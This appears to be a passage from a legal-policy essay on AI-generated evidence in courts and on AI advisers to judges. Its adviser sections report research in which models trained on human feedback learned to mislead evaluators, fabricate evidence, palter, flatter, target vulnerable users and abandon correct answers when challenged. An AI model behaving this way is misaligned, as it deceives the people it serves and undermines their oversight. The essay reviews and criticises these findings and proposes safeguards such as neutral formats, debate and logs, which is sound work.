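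There appears to be no public report of a vote on either AI draft at the Boston meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The judiciary has scheduled another meeting on the evidence rules and will post the agenda and materials at least seven days beforehand, according to PRIA's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Even if rulemakers published a new draft of Rule 707 in August 2027, it would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest on the usual timetable.

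### Ontario's approach

Ontario may act sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules for civil cases that a committee of judges and lawyers has sent to the province's attorney general. For evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated, a court could require details of the system, its training data and its inputs, and proof that the output is reliable. If a court found that someone had submitted AI-generated material without disclosing it, the material would be presumed inadmissible.

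The part most useful for reconstructions covers prompts, the instructions people give an AI system. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, points out that asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with colleagues' will produce a different result from asking about the worker's lack of productivity. Similarly, "show the collision" and "show the speeding truck hitting the car" will produce different videos. The rules wouldn't force lawyers to reveal their prompts, which may be confidential, but a judge could refuse to admit the output if they didn't.

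This gives judges more information about how a presentation became one-sided than current federal rules expressly require. But the presumption against undisclosed AI material could cause problems, depending on how the final text defines that material. Many phones automatically use AI to sharpen photographs, and a litigant may not know there was anything to disclose.

### When the judge who screens also decides

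In a *bench trial*, which has no jury, the same judge decides whether to admit the truck video and who caused the crash. Rule 104 lets judges consider inadmissible material when they rule on admissibility.

Federal appeals courts have mostly not treated the effect of prejudicial evidence on judges in bench trials as a problem. In *Gulf States Utilities v. Ecodyne* (1981), one court called excluding evidence for unfair prejudice in a bench trial "a useless procedure". It reasoned that a judge who can recognise an improper inference can also disregard it. Experiments by Wistrich and colleagues contradict this reasoning, since the judges in them failed to disregard inadmissible settlement demands.

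It would be better to have another judge rule on the video, although that takes time and a small court may have nobody to spare. Alternatively, the original judge could start with a written description and a few still images, and watch the video only if these don't settle the question. For instance, a judge could often exclude the invented phone without watching the video.

The gap is wider at sentencing, where Rule 1101 exempts courts from the federal rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege. Most states have similar exemptions. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the Supreme Court reasoned that a sentencing judge needs the fullest possible information about the offender's life, which strict rules would keep out. That is a good reason to let a judge hear many kinds of facts, but a much weaker one for accepting every form of presentation, since a court can learn what a family believes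 about a dead relative without watching his likeness say it.

The court in Horcasitas's appeal could act because constitutional law still requires basic fairness. But Arizona law doesn't require victims to disclose their statements in advance, and it protects them from cross-examination. There are humane reasons for this, since few people would want a lawyer to question a grieving mother. But it means the defence may first see a family's AI video when the judge does.

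About nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty, so for most of them sentencing is the most important hearing, and it takes place without a jury or most of the evidence rules. Neither Rule 707 nor the deepfake draft would change this. A modest reform would require anyone who plans to show AI-generated media at a sentencing to give the court and the other side the script and its writer's name a few days earlier. The defence could then object before the judge saw the video, and the family could still read the words aloud.

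## AI advisers to decision makers

The rules of evidence govern what the parties show a court, but not a memo that a judge's own AI assistant writes in chambers. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that over 60% of US federal judges surveyed had used an AI tool in their work, most often for legal research, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

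### How an adviser differs from an advocate

An advocate openly argues for one side, while a decision maker consults an adviser to find out which side is right, so the adviser's conclusion is itself evidence. A chemical company's lawyer will call its filter safe whether or not it is, but a reliable independent adviser will usually call it safe only if it is. Decision makers can reasonably trust the adviser more, but that trust means a slanted adviser can do more damage than a slanted lawyer.

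An adviser's arguments also go unanswered. Opposing lawyers can point out what an advocate omitted, but they and the appeals court may never see a memo that the judge keeps in chambers.

For *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) asked an AI agent to check whether a federal agency had properly answered public objections before repealing its environmental rules. In 18 minutes, the agent searched a file of 88,800 comments and produced a memo with precise citations. But it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search, so it could have missed an important objection. A judge who saw only the memo would have had no way to know this, however plainly the memo was worded.

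AI models also use persuasive techniques without being asked. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday requests for advice and found at least one such technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies, compared with 63% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which is not alarming in itself because useful advice includes reasons. Framing appeared in about a third of the AI replies and is a better reason for concern. The study had no human users, so it did not test whether these techniques persuaded anyone.

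People may not notice that an adviser is unreliable unless somebody tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had been right so far persuaded them 67% of the time in the last conversation, compared with 21% for an AI that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and an AI's record made no significant difference to how often it persuaded them.

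It was reasonable for participants to follow the advice, since undergraduates in a pretest got only 47% of the questions right with two answers to choose from. It is more worrying that judges, like the participants without feedback, usually don't find out whether they were right. Nobody can tell a judge what the right sentence was, whereas a doctor may eventually see a biopsy result.

### Training for approval

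Developers usually train language models partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. When raters can't check every answer, this training rewards answers for looking right as well as for being right.

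Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models with human feedback makes them more convincing without making them more accurate. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In one version of the story task, evaluators accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained and 65% afterward. The trained model had learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong answers.

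Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that mistakes in the setup probably caused much of this. The model that scored the answers never saw the story, so it couldn't reward correct ones. In about 87% of cases, the model in training saw too little of the story to work out the answer. After they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one version of the experiment and didn't rerun the tests with human evaluators, but their results give a strong reason to doubt that the original effect was as large as reported.

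Chandna and colleagues still accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The flawed setup also resembles what could happen in court, where a busy judge might rate an AI memo without reading the case file, much as the scoring model gave scores without access to the story.

The danger is clearer when developers train on the reactions of ordinary users instead of paid raters. Williams and Carroll (2024) did this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models targeted those users and treated the rest properly, which a test that averaged over all users could easily miss. The problem also arises in practice. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew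 an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

The resulting memo might also mislead without making any false statement. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80%. In one set of tests, the training also increased unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements.

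An AI that had learned to seek approval would probably tend to agree with judges. If judges gave high ratings to memos that supported the ruling they already favoured, training on those ratings would teach the AI to find such support. Ho and Martin saw a similar failure when they asked a model a question that attributed an invented holding to a real case. The model accepted the holding and reasoned from it.

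Asking an AI adviser to think again is a poor substitute for cross-examination. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may treat a request to reconsider as a sign that its first answer was wrong. A judge who asks "Are you sure?" might therefore cause the AI to abandon a correct answer.

### What AI advice has done in court

Courts have long used *risk scores*, which use facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that these scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

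Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of over-reliance in the available studies. Their best evidence is a randomized trial with 1,891 cases. Judges who received risk scores followed the recommendations 70% of the time, though they might often have made the same decisions anyway. They made about as many mistakes about who would reoffend as judges without the scores. In Virginia, the influence of risk scores declined over time, whereas growing dependence would have increased it.

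These results are weak evidence about how judges would respond to an AI that argues. A judge can't raise objections with a score, and may set it aside for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as how much punishment the crime deserves, but could discuss both with a language model. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI was much more persuasive than a bare statement of the AI's answer, though their participants weren't judges. The review also covers a 1975 study of bail hearings, in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. The prosecutors and judges may have been responding to the same facts, but the study is a reason not to assume that judges who resist scores will resist all advice.

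*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial of a conversational adviser. The researchers randomly gave 1,377 of 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan access to JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes. Most of these judges also received training in how to use it in their work. In a district where a typical share of judges had both access and training, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases, and the rate of appeals fell very slightly.

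This is good news about delay, and the appeal rate gives some reassurance about quality, but neither figure shows whether the advice changed who won. If JudgeGPT had nudged judges towards landlords, tenants couldn't have appealed on that ground without knowing about it. The training may have limited any such influence, because it led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving their own text and less for open-ended legal questions.

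An AI adviser could also make judges less susceptible to emotion. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal in which sympathy had apparently swayed federal judges, it followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was. A memo from such a model might draw a judge's attention back to the law. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that language models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy, since a model that always imposed the judges' average sentence would score perfectly even if every judge was too harsh.

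### Recording a first view

A judge could write down a provisional ruling before opening the AI's memo. The memo would then have less influence on the judge's first impression, and any later change of mind would be visible. Some evidence from medicine supports this, as physicians deferred more to AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

But recording a first view before seeing the AI's advice isn't enough by itself. All the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered the questions before talking to the adviser, and an AI that had always been wrong still persuaded those without feedback about half the time. The main objection to writing down a first view is that people may become attached to it. The dermatology physicians answered before seeing CORA's advice, and then often rejected advice that would have fixed their mistakes. A judge who has written a provisional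 ruling might likewise read the memo only to find support for it. Courts could reduce this risk by keeping the first view private and asking the judge to write down what would change it.

### A plain format, and the same memo written twice

A court could also require every AI memo to follow a fixed format, so that the AI couldn't choose which facts to emphasise. Suppose a judge has to sentence a man named Cole for burglary. A persuasive memo might read:

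> Ann Porter, a 71-year-old widow, was asleep in her own bed when Cole crept in through her kitchen. He stole the ring her late husband gave her. She has never seen it again, and she now sleeps with every light on. This was no youthful slip, because Cole already has two convictions for theft. Police rearrest more than one in three offenders with his risk score within two years. He points to a job he has held for a mere eight months. Nothing less than three years in prison would reflect what he took from her.

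A neutral memo in a fixed format might read:

> Cole, 27, admits burgling an occupied house at night and taking a laptop and a ring. The owner, Ann Porter, 71, was asleep upstairs. Police recovered the laptop, but the ring, a gift from her late husband, is still missing. She reports that she now sleeps with the lights on. Cole has two convictions for theft, the latest four years ago. Of 100 people with his risk score, police arrest about 35 again within two years and do not arrest the other 65. He has been in his current job for eight months, and his employer will keep him on if he stays out of prison. The available sentences range from probation to four years in prison. It is not known whether prison or probation would do more to reduce his risk.

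The judge learns nothing from the words "crept" and "mere", because the AI could use them about almost any burglar and any recent job. The two statements of Cole's risk report the same fact, but only the neutral one mentions the people who aren't rearrested. The persuasive memo also leaves out the recovered laptop, the date of the last conviction and the employer's promise, and deleting its adjectives wouldn't put them back. Requiring headings may therefore help more than banning emotive language, since a judge can see when a heading has nothing under it.

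Researchers could separate these effects with a third memo that presents all the neutral version's facts in the persuasive version's style. In the crisis-line experiment, the closest existing evidence, plainer wording weakened the effect of good advice as well as bad, so a neutral format would probably reduce the adviser's influence even when it is right.

The most serious objection is that removing emotion can hide morally important harm. Chief Justice Rehnquist worried about victims becoming faceless, and a heading such as "Victim impact: moderate" would do that to Porter. The neutral memo keeps the ring and the lights because they describe what the crime did to her, and drops only language that would fit any victim.

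This doesn't fully answer the objection. Some losses may be hard to grasp without hearing a person describe them, and a judge who reads 20 identical forms a day may stop imagining the people in them. But a sentencing court can hear from Porter herself, which is better than an AI in chambers supplying the emotion for her, because the defence can hear what she says and respond.

### Length limits and checked sources

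A cap on length would limit an AI's ability to persuade by volume of text. AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to match both their length and their speed, though the effect of a length limit alone is unknown. A cap would also force the AI to leave more out. A 300-word memo on 88,800 public comments would be easy to read, but what readers learned from it would depend almost entirely on which comments the AI chose. A better rule might cap the main memo and attach a list of the material the AI had left out.

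Checking sources can catch invented evidence. Ho and Martin cite a test in which leading AI legal-research products gave false information between 17% and 33% of the time. Two federal judges have acknowledged that staff used AI to draft orders containing fabricated material. Software can do some of the checking. In the experiment behind *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a program marked quotations that exactly matched the original text, and judges were told to trust only those. JudgeGPT lets judges open the passages it cites.

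However, a real quotation can still mislead, as some of CORA's citations apparently did. Software can check that a passage exists, but somebody has to read it to see whether it supports the claim and whether the next paragraph contradicts it.

### Advice for both sides

A judge could ask an AI for the best case on each side instead of a single recommendation, or have two AIs debate. In a debate, each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. AI safety researchers have studied debate as a way for people to supervise systems that are more expert than they are.

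Khan and colleagues had AI models argue about short stories to ordinary people or other AI models that couldn't read the stories. People chose the right answer 88% of the time when two AIs argued for different answers, 78% when a single AI argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, and 60% with no help.

The researchers also varied how persuasive the AIs were. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. A skilled debater with the right answer could use the story to show why its opponent was wrong, whereas nobody corrected a skilled single adviser. This is the best experimental reason to worry more about a persuasive adviser than about two persuasive advocates.

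Later results are more mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judging COVID-19 claims went from 63.2% to 70.1% correct after a debate, and from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing one AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), lay people judging unfamiliar scientific claims improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while those who heard a single adviser didn't improve. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so the difference in final accuracy (57.6% after a debate and 48.8% after a single adviser) could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which debate gave AI judges no consistent advantage when the debaters had no information that the judges lacked.

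Debate doesn't remove the influence of style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted lay people's verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The main objection to two-sided advice is that it can make one-sided evidence look balanced. If nearly all the evidence shows that a drug is dangerous, equally long memos for and against it may leave an official thinking that experts are divided. The experiments also used questions with known answers, but sentencing decisions rarely have a known right answer. Courts already hear two sides, and a private debate between AIs could introduce arguments that neither party made or had a chance to answer. The judge should therefore share any new argument with the parties before relying on it.

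### Logs that the parties can read

The parties could answer an AI's framing if they could see a log of the judge's questions, the AI's searches and sources, and the memo. Ho and Martin inspected their agent's steps and learned that it had read only ten results per search. A lawyer with the same log could have found the missing comments. Keeping such logs is practical, since Mehmood and colleagues had records of what judges asked JudgeGPT. No experiment seems to have tested whether giving the logs to the parties improves decisions.

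The main objection is that judges need privacy to think. A judge who expects both lawyers to read every question may avoid asking basic ones or may switch to a personal account that leaves no court record. Ho and Martin stress that deliberations need protection and give the example of an AI company that could study a judge's prompts while it has a case before that judge. Courts also keep law clerks' memos confidential, so treating an AI's memo differently may seem odd.

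A clerk with a slant affects one judge's cases, but a popular AI model with the same slant could affect thousands of judges at once, and no single case would reveal the pattern. A reasonable compromise would be to give the parties the AI's memo, searches and sources but keep the judge's questions private. The parties wouldn't see a leading question, but they could often infer it from the AI's answer.

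### Rules for developers and courts

Some developers have written standards against manipulation. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models limits them to legitimate means of persuasion, such as evidence and sound argument. It permits appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, which is close to Maroney's test for when a judge's anger is justified. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, forbids steering users through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025. These documents describe the companies' intentions, and only tests with people can show whether a model's advice influences them more than it should.

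Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously distort people's decisions in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban would rarely cover a one-sided legal memo, because someone would have to show both a manipulative technique and a serious effect on the judge's ability to make an informed decision.

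The Act's rules on high-risk systems are more relevant, because they cover AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Such systems must keep logs and allow effective human oversight, which includes making the people overseeing them aware of automation bias. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2, 2027. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* points out that human oversight works poorly if the AI gives way whenever a person challenges it.

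The United States has no equivalent national rule for judges. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe the American approach as cautious and fragmented, partly because of early experience with risk scores. Ho and Martin report that about 20% of the federal judges in a 2026 survey banned AI in their chambers, 18% discouraged it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy. They argue against bans because lawyers will keep using AI, and judges who have never tried it will be less able to spot its mistakes. They propose a secure, court-run system where judges can compare models. Courts could also use it to test memo formats on judges, whom most persuasion experiments have left out.

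In July 2025, the federal courts received interim guidance against delegating core judicial functions to AI. The guidance is sensible, but it is hard to tell which tasks count as core. For example, a judge who would never let an AI decide a case might still let it choose which ten comments to read.
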